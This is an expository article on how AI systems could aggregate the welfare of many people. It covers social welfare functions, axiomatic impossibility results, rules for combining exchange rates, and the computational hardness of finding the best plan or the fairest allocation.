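# Computing welfare trade-offs among many people: limits, approximations and guarantees for AI systems

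## What a system computes when it weighs the welfare of many people

Welfare aggregation uses facts about how well many people fare to rank the actions that would affect them. Economists and moral philosophers supply the rules for the ranking. Computer scientists study how much computation those rules require and whether a machine could finish it in a useful time. Both kinds of research apply wherever software makes or recommends decisions for a whole population.

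Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) give an invented example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. A logistics company deploys a learning agent, a program that adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward, and sets the reward to the number of completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but complaints arrive from places where the service has got worse, perhaps because deliveries are easiest where many customers live close together. The engineers raise the reward for the neglected places, and service then gets worse elsewhere. Because the company never specified how to weigh one customer against another, the agent favoured whichever customers added most to the total.

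### The task in four steps

Suppose a public agency must choose a relief plan after a flood, and a system advises it. The system has four things to do.

1. **Predict.** For every plan and every person, it estimates a welfare vector: a list of numbers saying how well that person would fare on each dimension (health, income, freedom and so on). With n people and d dimensions, each plan gets a table of n rows and d columns.
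2. **Combine the dimensions.** It reduces each row to one number, v_i, the welfare of person i under that plan. The simplest method is a weighted sum, though philosophers and economists dispute whether any set of weights is the right one.
3. **Combine the people.** It turns the numbers v_1, …, v_n into a single score for the plan.
4. **Search.** It looks for the plan with the highest score, and must answer before a deadline.

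The rule in the third step is a social welfare function. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) define it for elections as a function that takes the utility each voter would get from an alternative and returns one number for that alternative's quality. Nothing in the definition depends on voting, so it also applies to relief plans.

Technical papers often merge the second and third steps. Fan and colleagues point out that the entries of a reward vector can represent either criteria such as cost and time or separate users whom the program should treat fairly. The algebra is the same in both cases, so readers have to check whether a theorem about "n objectives" concerns n people or n dimensions of one person's life.

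### Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare

Three social welfare functions dominate the literature. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare. Nash welfare, which takes its name from John Nash's work on bargaining, is the product, or equivalently for ranking purposes the geometric mean. Egalitarian welfare is the welfare of the worst-off person. Three people and three options are enough to pull them apart:

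| Option | Welfare of the three people | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| B | 8, 5, 4 | 17 | 160 | 4 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. All three columns use the same predictions, so better forecasting would not settle the choice.

A single formula covers all three functions. The p-mean raises each person's welfare to the power p, averages the results, and then undoes the power:

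W_p(v) = ((1/n) Σ v_i^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks options exactly as the sum does. As p tends to 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as p tends to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026), in *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, describe p as a control on the trade-off between efficiency and fairness: the lower it goes, the more weight falls on people with low welfare. In the example, A comes first for any p above roughly 0.56, B comes first from there down to about −2.25, and C takes over below that. (Fan and colleagues print the 1/n outside the bracket. For a fixed p and a fixed population this multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone, but the expression then no longer tends to the geometric mean as p approaches 0.)

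*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) gives the standard justification for this family of formulas. Welfare must rise when one person gains and nobody loses, and the function must treat everyone alike, change continuously and, other things equal, favour the more equal outcome. Together with some related conditions, these requirements leave only the p-means with p no greater than 1, which include Nash welfare, and functions that rank options identically to them. The minimum is a limiting case outside this set. It can fail the first requirement, since it doesn't change when someone who is not the worst off gains.

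Utilitarian welfare meets the weak demand for equality, that a transfer reducing inequality must not lower welfare, but not the strong demand that it must raise welfare. Moving 4 units from the second person to the third in option A changes (9, 9, 1) to (9, 5, 5). The sum stays at 19, while the product rises from 81 to 225 and the minimum from 1 to 5. Endriss's *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls the utilitarian ordering "blind" to such transfers. Fan and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which equal weights favour 10 for one user and nothing for the other over 4 for each.

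Egalitarian welfare ranks (5, 5, 5) above (1000, 1000, 4.9) because it considers only the worst-off person. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) calls it fair but too conservative about efficiency. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's welfare, is the usual compromise because the product is high only when welfare is both high and fairly even.

The functions also differ in what they require from the first two steps, and this matters in practice. Suppose the system had recorded the third person's welfare on a scale ten times finer, so that 1, 4 and 5 became 10, 40 and 50. This change of units makes the sums 28, 53 and 60, so the utilitarian winner changes from A to C. The minima become 9, 5 and 5, so the egalitarian winner changes from C to A. All three products grow tenfold, so B still has the largest. Endriss shows that only the Nash ranking is unaffected by rescaling one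 person's numbers.

The drawback of that immunity is that Nash welfare depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to the third person's score under every option leaves the utilitarian order unchanged, but changes the products to 891, 560 and 375, which puts A first. Under the convention that Nguyen and Elbassioni adopt, an option scores zero for any p at or below 0 if anyone's welfare is zero. With a million people, every plan may well leave somebody at zero, and then all the plans tie. The system's builders therefore have to decide what zero means before using the function to rank options.

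When predictions are uncertain, the system must also choose whether to average over possible outcomes before or after applying the welfare function. Fan and colleagues compare two policies for two users. The first tosses a coin and gives the winner 1 and the loser 0, while the second gives each user slightly less than 0.5. If the system averages before applying Nash welfare, it treats the first policy as (0.5, 0.5) and ranks it higher. If it averages afterwards, the first policy scores zero because one user gets nothing in every outcome. Fan and colleagues average afterwards so that a policy that is unfair in every outcome cannot count as fair. The order makes no difference for utilitarian welfare.

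### What computer scientists mean by "hard"

Complexity theorists study how the number of basic steps a method takes, such as additions or comparisons, grows with the size of its input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the usual definition of a method's running time, which is the largest number of steps it needs on any input of a given size. A method runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Comparing every plan on a list with every other plan takes polynomial time, because doubling the number of plans roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

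If the agency may fund any combination of relief projects, the number of possible plans grows exponentially, doubling with each extra project. Twenty projects give about a million combinations. Sixty give more than a billion billion, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need over 36 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster would let the agency consider about ten more projects in the same time.

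A problem is usually called "tractable" if it can be solved in polynomial time, but this is only a rough guide to whether it can be solved in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a method needing n^1000 steps would count as tractable although nobody could run it, while the running time of some exponential methods grows so slowly that they finish quickly on any input of practical interest.

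For many problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time method, yet anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but only a glance to check. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. So a fast method for an NP-hard welfare problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling, routing and map colouring, on which people have worked for decades.

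Such a proof rules out a fast method only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Hardness results about welfare therefore carry the condition "unless P = NP". Most specialists think the two differ. William Gasarch reported in *And the winner is Harambe!* (2019) that about 80% of respondents to his third poll of researchers believed this, as did 99% of those who in his judgement had thought about the problem a lot. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) puts the first figure for the same poll at 88%. Late in 2026 Anthropic published a machine-checked proof, by one of its AI models, of a related conjecture about algebraic formulas, but that result leaves P versus NP open, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains.

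When finding the best plan is NP-hard, a system can look for one that is provably close to the best, and the approximation ratio measures how close. A method for maximising welfare with a ratio of 0.9 returns, on every input, a plan with at least 90% of the best achievable welfare. Some papers state the reciprocal, so a "loss" of 1.45 is a guarantee of about 0.69. For minimisation problems, the ratio limits how far the result can exceed the minimum. For example, a city might want to post as few guards as possible at street junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. This problem is NP-hard, but a simple polynomial-time method never posts more than twice the minimum number of guards.

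A ratio for Nash welfare can refer to either the geometric mean or the product, so it is important to check which one is meant. If the system in the three-person example returned C when B was best by Nash welfare, it would reach 92% of the best geometric mean but only 78% of the best product. With a million people, a 1% shortfall in the geometric mean divides the product by a number with more than 4,000 digits. This is one reason researchers state guarantees for Nash welfare in terms of the geometric mean.

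Maximising Nash welfare over a sequence of decisions is hard even to approximate closely. Fan and colleagues prove that the problem is APX-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within some fixed ratio of the optimum, unless P = NP. For an APX-hard problem, it may be possible to guarantee 70% of the optimum but not 99%.

All these terms describe the worst case. To prove a problem hard, a theorist constructs inputs that encode another hard problem, and those inputs need not resemble real cases. Mole gives the example of the video game Tetris, where certain questions about how many lines a player can complete are hard even to approximate. The proof uses block sequences designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show that the random sequences players meet are hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise lists NP-hard problems that existing methods solve quickly on large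 classes of practical inputs. A hardness theorem for welfare rules out a fast method that succeeds every time. How often a given system would meet a hard case is an empirical question, and Mole warns that the answer is rarely known.

### The cost of scoring a list

In the simplest version of the agency's problem, a million people live in the flooded region, the system tracks ten dimensions of welfare, and officials have drawn up 100 plans. The table already contains the predictions. To score every plan by a weighted sum, the system multiplies each of the 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 numbers by a weight and adds up the results for each plan, which takes about a billion multiplications and as many additions. An ordinary processor does that in roughly a second. The table would take up about eight gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

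Replacing the sum with a fairer function barely changes the amount of computation. The minimum takes one comparison per person per plan. Nash welfare needs slightly more care, because the product of a million scores of around 5 has almost 700,000 digits and overflows any standard number format. The system can add the logarithms of the scores instead, which gives the same ranking. Computing all 100 million logarithms for the whole list takes seconds at most.

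The work is also easy to divide. Each of a thousand machines can take a thousand people and return one subtotal (or one minimum) per plan. For eight billion people, the same calculation would take a single processor a little over two hours, and a thousand processors about eight seconds. If many people are alike in the relevant respects, the system can group them into types, as Nguyen and Elbassioni do to describe large populations, then score each type and multiply by the number of people in it. A million people who fall into 200 types need only 200,000 additions for all ten dimensions and all 100 plans.

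The running time is n × d × k for n people, d dimensions and k listed plans. This is polynomial, and doubling the population only doubles the work, so the difficulty must come from something other than the number of people.

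## Axiomatic results on combining several dimensions of welfare

The billion multiplications in the flood example require a weight for each of the ten dimensions, and computing power cannot determine those weights. Somebody has to decide how much income makes up for a given loss of health, whether a unit of health counts the same for everyone, and whether to combine the dimensions or the people first. Until then, "the best plan" is undefined, so a machine cannot search for it. Social choice theorists study such decisions by stating conditions that a good method should meet and proving which methods, if any, meet them all.

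### List's multidimensional version of Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets a short list of mild conditions. His framework gives each person a single ranking. Christian List, in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* (2002), gives each person several, one for every dimension. With n people and k dimensions, the input is n × k rankings of the available plans. The output is one overall ranking, which must compare every pair of plans and contain no cycles. List first considers four conditions:

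- **Universal domain.** The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone ranks plan X above plan Y on every dimension, X comes out above Y.
- **Independence.** The order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two on each dimension, and no third plan affects it.
- **No double dictatorship.** No single person's ranking on a single dimension always settles the outcome.

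No method meets all four. Each person's ranking on each dimension can be treated as a separate voter's ranking, so n people with k dimensions amount to nk voters, and Arrow's original theorem applies to them. Majority voting among dimensions can fail even for one person. Suppose the person's order of three plans is X, Y, Z on health, Y, Z, X on income and Z, X, Y on freedom. Two dimensions favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so the vote finds no best plan.

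The political theorist David Miller had hoped that separating the dimensions would help avoid voting cycles. People whose disagreements about industrial policy as a whole follow no clear pattern might have single-peaked preferences about growth, employment and ecological sustainability taken one at a time. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along one line so that each person has a favourite point and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. Majority voting on a dimension with this pattern produces no cycles.

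List grants Miller's assumption that people's rankings are single-peaked within every dimension. A method can then avoid making one person a dictator, but List proves that it must make one dimension dominant: whenever everyone prefers X to Y on that dimension, the method ranks X above Y, however people rank them on the other dimensions. His proof starts with cases in which everyone agrees within each dimension. These cases are trivially single-peaked and contain only k different rankings, one for each dimension, which can combine in any way. Arrow's theorem therefore applies as if the k dimensions were voters, and makes one of them the dictator. The second step extends the result to cases where people disagree on the remaining dimensions by placing a third plan between the two being compared.

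List offers lexicographic hierarchies as a class of methods that remain possible. Such a method might take a majority vote on the most important dimension and use the next one only to break a tie. In a large population, this comes close to ignoring every dimension but the first. If each of a million people were equally likely to favour either of two plans on health, the vote would tie less than once in a thousand comparisons, so income would hardly ever count. List considers a hierarchy defensible when decision makers agree on the order of importance, but adds that they often disagree more about priorities than about the options.

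Using more information than rankings provide can avoid this problem. A ranking shows that someone is healthier under X, but not by how much, or whether the gain outweighs their own loss of income or another person's loss of health. In *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004), List replaces the rankings with numerical welfare functions, as the economist Amartya Sen had done for a single dimension, and asks which comparisons the numbers support. Under conditions like Arrow's, too little comparability across people leads to the dictatorship of one person, and too little across dimensions leads to the dominance of one dimension. A range of methods becomes available only with enough of both kinds of comparability.

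The weighted sum is one of them, so a system that uses it relies on comparisons of both kinds, whether or not its designers have defended them. But the comparisons needn't be exact. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models a case where some comparisons between people hold and others are left undecided, and finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a relatively small set of options.

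### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

List's results leave open what the numbers for each dimension mean, and this can differ between dimensions. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the health grades "poor", "fair" and "good". An interval scale also gives meaningful differences, but its zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. A ratio scale has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) suggest that welfare may mix all three, with pleasure on a ratio scale, the satisfaction of preferences on an interval scale and the contemplation of beauty on an ordinal one.

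Suppose the agency codes the three health grades as 1, 2 and 3. Plan X gives a person good health and an income score of 10, and plan Y gives fair health and a score of 12. The sums are 13 for X and 14 for Y, so Y ranks higher. The codes 1, 2 and 9 would record the same grades equally well, but the sums would then be 19 and 14, so the choice of codes determines which plan ranks higher.

Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that requiring the ranking to stay the same under harmless recoding severely limits which methods are possible. In the version that Hedden and Nebel state, the dimensions fall into two or more groups, with no comparability between groups. The method must handle any numbers, satisfy the weak Pareto condition, and avoid abrupt changes when the numbers change slightly. Every method that meets all these requirements ranks by one group of dimensions alone and ignores the others, even for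 breaking ties.

The phrase "any numbers whatever" includes negative numbers. This matters in practice because the system can multiply the dimensions together if every dimension has a true zero and all scores are above it. Rescaling one dimension then doesn't change the ranking, just as rescaling one person's numbers doesn't change the Nash ranking. The system's designers would still have to choose an exponent for each dimension, which acts as a weight. This method doesn't work with an ordinal dimension such as the health grades.

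Hedden and Nebel consider several other escapes. A system could treat every dimension as merely ordinal, but this throws information away. It could instead enrich each ordinal dimension with Borda scores, which count how many other plans each plan beats on that dimension. They object that this is arbitrary. It is also unstable for a system that generates its own candidate plans. If X beats Y on health, adding three useless plans whose health results fall between theirs raises X's health score by three and leaves Y's unchanged. Allowing abrupt jumps makes room for strict priorities between dimensions, but Hedden and Nebel find such priorities implausible for many concepts. They also doubt that comparisons across dimensions can play the role that comparisons across people play in List's results, because comparing how much a person knows with how much pleasure she feels seems nonsensical to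 them.

Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the recoding requirement, which they think rests on too restrictive a view of how measurement constrains aggregation. Without that requirement, the proof that overall comparisons are impossible no longer works. The agency would still have to decide which comparison to use, and Hedden and Nebel don't claim otherwise.

### Combining dimensions first or people first

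Even with comparable numbers for everything, the system's designers must choose the order of the two combining steps. Take two people, two dimensions and two plans, and suppose the designers want to add up dimensions but protect whoever is worst off:

| Plan | Person 1 (health, income) | Person 2 (health, income) | Add within each person, then take the minimum | Take the minimum within each dimension, then add |
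|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

P scores 4 and Q scores 2 under the first procedure, but P scores 0 and Q scores 2 under the second, although both apply the same two operations to the same table. The order would not matter if both steps used the sum, if both used the minimum, or if both used a p-mean with the same p and equal weights. It matters here because the designers treat inequality between people differently from imbalance within one person's life.

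*Inequality of wellbeing* (2012) compares two indices that differ only in this order and finds it more attractive to combine the dimensions first. One consideration is the correlation between dimensions. Under another plan, R, the first person has (4, 4) and the second has (0, 0). Within each dimension, both R and P have one person at 4 and one at 0, so the second procedure scores both plans 0. The first procedure scores P at 4 and R at 0, because under R the same person is badly off in both dimensions.

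The second procedure also conflicts with people's interests. If both people weigh health and income equally, each is better off under P, yet the procedure picks Q. Combining each person's dimensions first avoids this and lets the system use different weights for different people. Sevilla (2018) defends that approach in *MCDA or preference-based social welfare functions?* as non-paternalistic because it respects each person's judgement about the relative value of health, wealth and other benefits.

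There are still reasons to favor Q. If a health score of 0 means death, no income makes up for it, and the mistake is to add the two numbers at all. An agency that must guarantee everyone a minimum of health also has a reason to examine health separately. Sometimes the available data allow only combining people first, which needs just separate statistics on health and income, whereas combining dimensions first needs both figures for the same person. Both orders take about the same amount of computation.

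### Aggregating people's exchange rates

If the agency wants one set of weights for everybody, it could ask people for their exchange rates and combine the answers. Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, study this problem with environmental harms, but the mathematics applies equally to health and income. Each voter states, for every pair of activities, how much of one is as bad as a unit of the other. The median is an obvious way to combine the answers for a single pair, since it limits the influence of extreme ones. The trouble starts with three activities:

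| | Gallons of gasoline per unit of cleared forest | Bags of trash per gallon of gasoline | Bags of trash per unit of cleared forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent, because the first two numbers in each row multiply to the third, but the medians are inconsistent, because the first two multiply to 200 × 2 = 400, which is not the third median. A policy that spares one unit of forest but adds 350 bags of trash would be harmful according to the direct rate and beneficial according to the rate calculated through gasoline.

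The combined rates must therefore depart from some medians, and Conitzer and colleagues look for the smallest departure. They first try the consistent rates with the least total absolute difference from the votes, which here are 200, 1.5 and 300. But if the voters measure forest in units 10,000 times smaller, the rate between gasoline and trash changes from 1.5 to 2, even though no voter has changed their view of either. This happens because large numbers dominate the total, and the new units change which numbers are large.

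Two further axioms exclude this. The outcome must not depend on the choice of units, nor on whether voters state a rate as trash per gallon or gallons per bag. Conitzer and colleagues also ask that the rule choose the median when there are only two activities, and that its measure of disagreement be a sum over voters and over pairs. With a slightly strengthened version of the condition on units, exactly one rule remains. It chooses the consistent rates t that minimise

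Σ_i Σ_(a,b) |log t_ab − log t_ab,i|

where t_ab,i is voter i's rate between activities a and b. Taking logarithms makes the rule respond to ratios, so a change of units adds the same constant to both terms and cancels out. The rule can leave ties. On the three votes above, (200, 1.5, 300), (150, 2, 300) and (200, 2, 400) all do equally well, since each departs from one median by a factor of 4/3.

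This rule is easy to compute. Taking logarithms turns the requirement that rates multiply correctly into a requirement that they add correctly, which makes the task a linear program, an optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. For ten dimensions and a million voters, the program has 45 million variables for the disagreements alone, but that number grows only in proportion to the population. Conitzer and colleagues also tried a shortcut that repeatedly resets one activity's value to the median of the values the votes imply for it. They constructed a case where the shortcut gets stuck short of the optimum, but on artificial votes with up to 20 activities or 100 voters, it was much faster than the exact method and its answers were indistinguishable in quality.

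The harder problems lie outside the computation. Conitzer and colleagues show that their rule can be interpreted as the best statistical estimate of a true exchange rate from noisy votes, but they doubt that an objective rate exists. They leave open how voters might gain by misreporting, and expect people to find exact rates hard to state. How many questions it takes to learn someone's weights is a separate problem. A common rate also overrides the individual judgements that Sevilla wants to respect.

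### Options that no exchange rate can rank

Some philosophers deny that a person must have an exchange rate for every pair of goods. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting for the Free French and staying with his mother. It seems that the student would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute a little more to the fight than he had thought. If the two options were equally good, that slight improvement would settle the choice.

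Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify such cases. Some reduce all objectives to one score, which makes any two options either equal or ranked. Others list the undominated options, those for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. That list includes incommensurable options, but it can also include equally good ones and pairs where the choice is obvious. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be undominated if eating cake is one of the objectives.

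Four options show how far the argument goes. Let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on income:

| Option | Health, income | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| A+ | 6.1, 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| B | 4, 6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| C | 6.5, 1 | 3.2 | 3.75 | 4.3 |

A system with the fixed weight 0.5 ranks A and B as equal and A+ above B, so it never identifies a hard choice. A system that lists undominated options keeps A+, B and C, although C looks like a poor option. Wang is right about these two systems. But a third system could treat every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as permissible and rank one option above another only when all these weights agree. It would give no ranking between A and B, and still none between A+ and B, which is the pattern that the small improvement reveals in the student's case. It would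 also rank C below A, which the system that lists undominated options cannot do.

Wang sketches this remedy as an ensemble of scoring rules that must be unanimous, but does not test it. The check needs little computation because a weighted sum is linear in the weights, so the system has to try only the extreme points of the permissible range. Economists use similar methods: Argyris, Østerdal and Hussain (2025), in *Value-driven Multidimensional Welfare Analysis*, compare European populations using a dominance approach, which looks for populations that come out ahead under a whole set of admissible ways of combining the dimensions. The limitation Wang identifies therefore applies to systems with one fixed set of weights, or with none, and optimisers in general can avoid it.

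It is open to dispute whether the ensemble detects incommensurability, though, because it would give the same output if a correct weight existed and the designers merely didn't know it. Wang insists that ignorance and incommensurability are different, but the difference lies in the designers' reasons for choosing the range of weights. The output also depends on how wide that range is. If it runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, every weight ranks A+ above B and the hard choice disappears. Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the orthodox view that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. If that view is right, there is no incommensurability to detect.

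Wang's claim that all current AI agents have this problem is weakest for language models. He concedes that his argument about optimisation may not apply to them directly, because they produce text by prediction. Instead, he points out that no study has shown that they can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. He also doubts that training on human choices would teach them to. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed the preference while deliberating, and the recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

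A system can be useful without resolving a hard choice, either by giving officials the undominated options or by deferring to them whenever different permissible weights lead to different choices. Wang cites researchers who simulated hundreds of liver-allocation policies and left policymakers to choose among the undominated ones. He objects that deferring defeats the purpose of automation where decisions must be fast, as in driving. A flood agency with a day to decide, however, can consult its officials.

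The length of the list is a bigger obstacle for such an agency. If 100 plans had independent random scores on ten dimensions, one plan would beat another on all ten in only about one of every thousand comparisons. On average, more than 90 of the plans would remain undominated. Treating each of a million people as a separate objective would leave practically all the plans on the list. Using a range of weights shortens the list, as it did by removing C above, but several plans may remain, and the system may have to pick one if nobody answers in time. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often unfitting for a choice like the student's.

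## Theorems on the difficulty of finding the best action

Once officials have settled the weights and chosen a welfare function, "the best plan" is well defined and a system can search for it. Scoring a list of 100 plans takes seconds, but agencies rarely start with a list of plans. They start with possible measures, such as repairing a pump or opening a shelter, and must decide which ones to take, in what order and for whose benefit. As the number of measures grows, the number of possible plans soon becomes too large for any machine to score them all. For many versions of this task, computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can find the best plan quickly in every case unless P = NP.

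### From one action to any combination

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) considers progressively harder versions of the problem. He removes the need to forecast by giving the decision maker an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals the value of any plan's outcome in one step.

Finding the best action in a list of n is easy. The machine queries the oracle about each action in turn and stores the best so far, which takes 3 + 5n instructions by Stenseke's count. If every action has several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and these add up, the machine makes n queries for each value. With as many values as actions, the total is n² queries, which is still polynomial.

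Combinations are harder because actions interact. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple both taste excellent alone and dreadful together, so rating the ingredients doesn't rate the salad. Likewise, a flood shelter is worth little unless somebody also repairs the road to it, and two pumps on one canal may do no more than one. Order can matter too, since the supply trucks have to come after the road repair. The table counts the plans that the machine would have to ask about:

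| Actions available | Choose one | Up to two, order ignored | Any number, order ignored | Any number, order counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 × 10^18 |
| 60 | 60 | 1,830 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^82 |

With up to two actions per plan, the count is n(n + 1)/2. With any number it is 2^n − 1, and if order counts it grows like the factorial n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. At a billion plans a second, a machine would get through every combination of 20 actions in about a millisecond, but every ordered combination would take it about 210 years. (For the unordered combinations of 60, Stenseke gives 37 billion years, which would be right for one combination a second. At the billion a second he assumes, the answer is about 37 years.)

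If actions can interact in any way, every exact method needs 2^n − 1 oracle queries in the worst case. If a method skipped a plan, that plan might have the highest value, and the oracle's answers about the other plans would not reveal this. The bound would hold even if P equalled NP.

Real projects interact in more limited ways. Suppose they interact only in pairs. Each of 60 projects adds one unit of welfare, but some pairs conflict because both projects need the same helicopter, and choosing both reduces welfare by two units. A table of 60 values and at most 1,770 pairs now describes the whole problem, so the system needs no oracle. Dropping one project from a conflicting pair loses one unit and avoids a loss of at least two, so the best plan is the largest set of projects without conflicts. Finding such a set is still NP-hard in general.

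This problem is equivalent to the earlier one of posting guards at street junctions. Each project is a junction, and each conflict is a street joining two of them. Every street needs a guard on at least one end, so no street joins two unguarded junctions. The unguarded junctions therefore form a conflict-free set, which is largest when the guards are fewest. A fast method for choosing projects would therefore also solve the guard problem quickly. Approximation is even harder here than for guards, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a conflict-free set whose size is any fixed fraction of the largest possible.

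The kind of interaction between projects affects the difficulty as much as the number of projects does. When projects only reinforce each other in pairs, polynomial-time methods find the best combination, even if some projects cost more than they yield on their own. The number of people hardly affects the difficulty, because the system only needs the amount that each project and each pair adds to the total.

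### Dividing indivisible items

When a welfare function gives weight to fairness, the best choice for one item can depend on who gets the others, even if the items' effects are independent. Suppose the agency has boats, generators and tents to hand out, and each item must go whole to one person. Person i values item j at u_ij, and values are additive, so a person's welfare is the sum of the values of the items they receive. With 20 items and five people there are 5^20 allocations, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A machine that scored a billion allocations a second would need a little over a day to check them all. For 30 items it would need more than 29,000 years.

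The system can maximise utilitarian welfare by giving each item to whoever values it most. This works because total welfare is the sum of what each item is worth to its recipient, so the system can decide each item separately. For 20 items and five people, it reads 100 numbers and doesn't need to search through possible allocations. This method fails for maximising the minimum or product of people's welfare, because the amount an item adds to either depends on what its recipient already has.

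A reduction proves that no other shortcut always works, unless P = NP. It starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can form two groups with equal totals. Partition is a classic NP-hard problem. To turn it into an allocation problem, take two people and create one item for each number, which both people value at exactly that number. Call the grand total 2T. If one person receives items worth x, the other receives 2T − x, and the three welfare functions behave as follows:

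- The sum is always 2T, so every allocation is a utilitarian optimum.
- The minimum is at most T, and reaches T only when x = T.
- The product is x(2T − x) = T² − (x − T)², which reaches T² only when x = T.

Any method that maximises the minimum or the product will therefore find an equal split whenever one exists. A fast method for either would solve the partition problem quickly, and so every problem in NP.

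For example, items worth 5, 7, 8, 12 and 16 divide equally, since 8 + 16 = 5 + 7 + 12 = 24. If the last item is worth 14 instead, the total is 46, but no group adds up to 23. The best division is then 22 and 24, which has a product of 528, compared with 529 for an equal split.

The same argument works for the p-mean with any p below 1, because for a fixed total, the p-mean is highest only when the two people have equal welfare. In the range from egalitarian to utilitarian welfare, the sum is the only p-mean to which the argument does not apply. The proof also extends to larger groups if we add, for each extra person, one item that is worth T to them and nothing to anyone else.

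On its own, this reduction shows only that the problem is hard when the values are very long numbers, because partition is hard only in that case. If 20 items are worth between 1 and 100 each, the system can keep a table of the subtotals it can reach, with at most 2,001 entries, and update it once per item. That takes about 40,000 steps. With 50-digit values, the table would be impossibly large, but the system could still get close to the best division. According to *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (2023), for any fixed number of people, some methods come within any chosen percentage of the Nash optimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the permitted error.

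With many people, finding the best allocation can be hard even when the item values are small numbers. Akrami, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances*, study cases where every item is worth either p or q to each person, where p is less than q. If p divides q (as with 3 and 6), their algorithm finds the Nash optimum in polynomial time. If p is at least 3 and has no common factor with q other than 1 (as with 3 and 7), the problem is NP-hard.

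### Why even a near-optimal division can be hard

*APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* (Lee, 2015) proves that getting very close to the best geometric mean is NP-hard when the number of people is unrestricted. The proof again starts from the guard problem, in cities where exactly three streets meet at every junction. Earlier researchers had shown that it is NP-hard to tell whether such a city with N junctions can be guarded by about 0.5103N guards or needs at least 0.5155N.

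Lee creates one person for every junction and one for every street, and three sorts of item:

- **Passes.** There are 0.5103N of these. Each is worth 1 to any junction person and nothing to a street person.
- **Contested items.** There is one for each end of each street. It is worth 1/3 to the person for that junction and slightly more than 1/3 to the person for that street.
- **Private items.** Each street person has one, which nobody else values. Together with one contested item it brings that person to exactly 1.

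If 0.5103N guards are enough, everyone can reach at least 1. The person for each guarded junction takes one of the passes, and the person for each unguarded junction takes the three contested items there. Every street has a guard on at least one end, so at least one of its contested items is still free, and the street's person can take that item to reach 1.

If the city needs more guards, some streets have no pass-holder at either end. The people at both ends and the person for the street then all want the same contested items, and a fixed share of the population gets only about 2/3. This lowers the best achievable geometric mean by a factor of at least 1.00008. A method that always came closer to the optimum than this factor could therefore distinguish the two kinds of city.

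The problem is therefore APX-hard. *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) explains that, unless P = NP, this rules out a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is a family of polynomial-time methods that can get as close to the optimum as desired.

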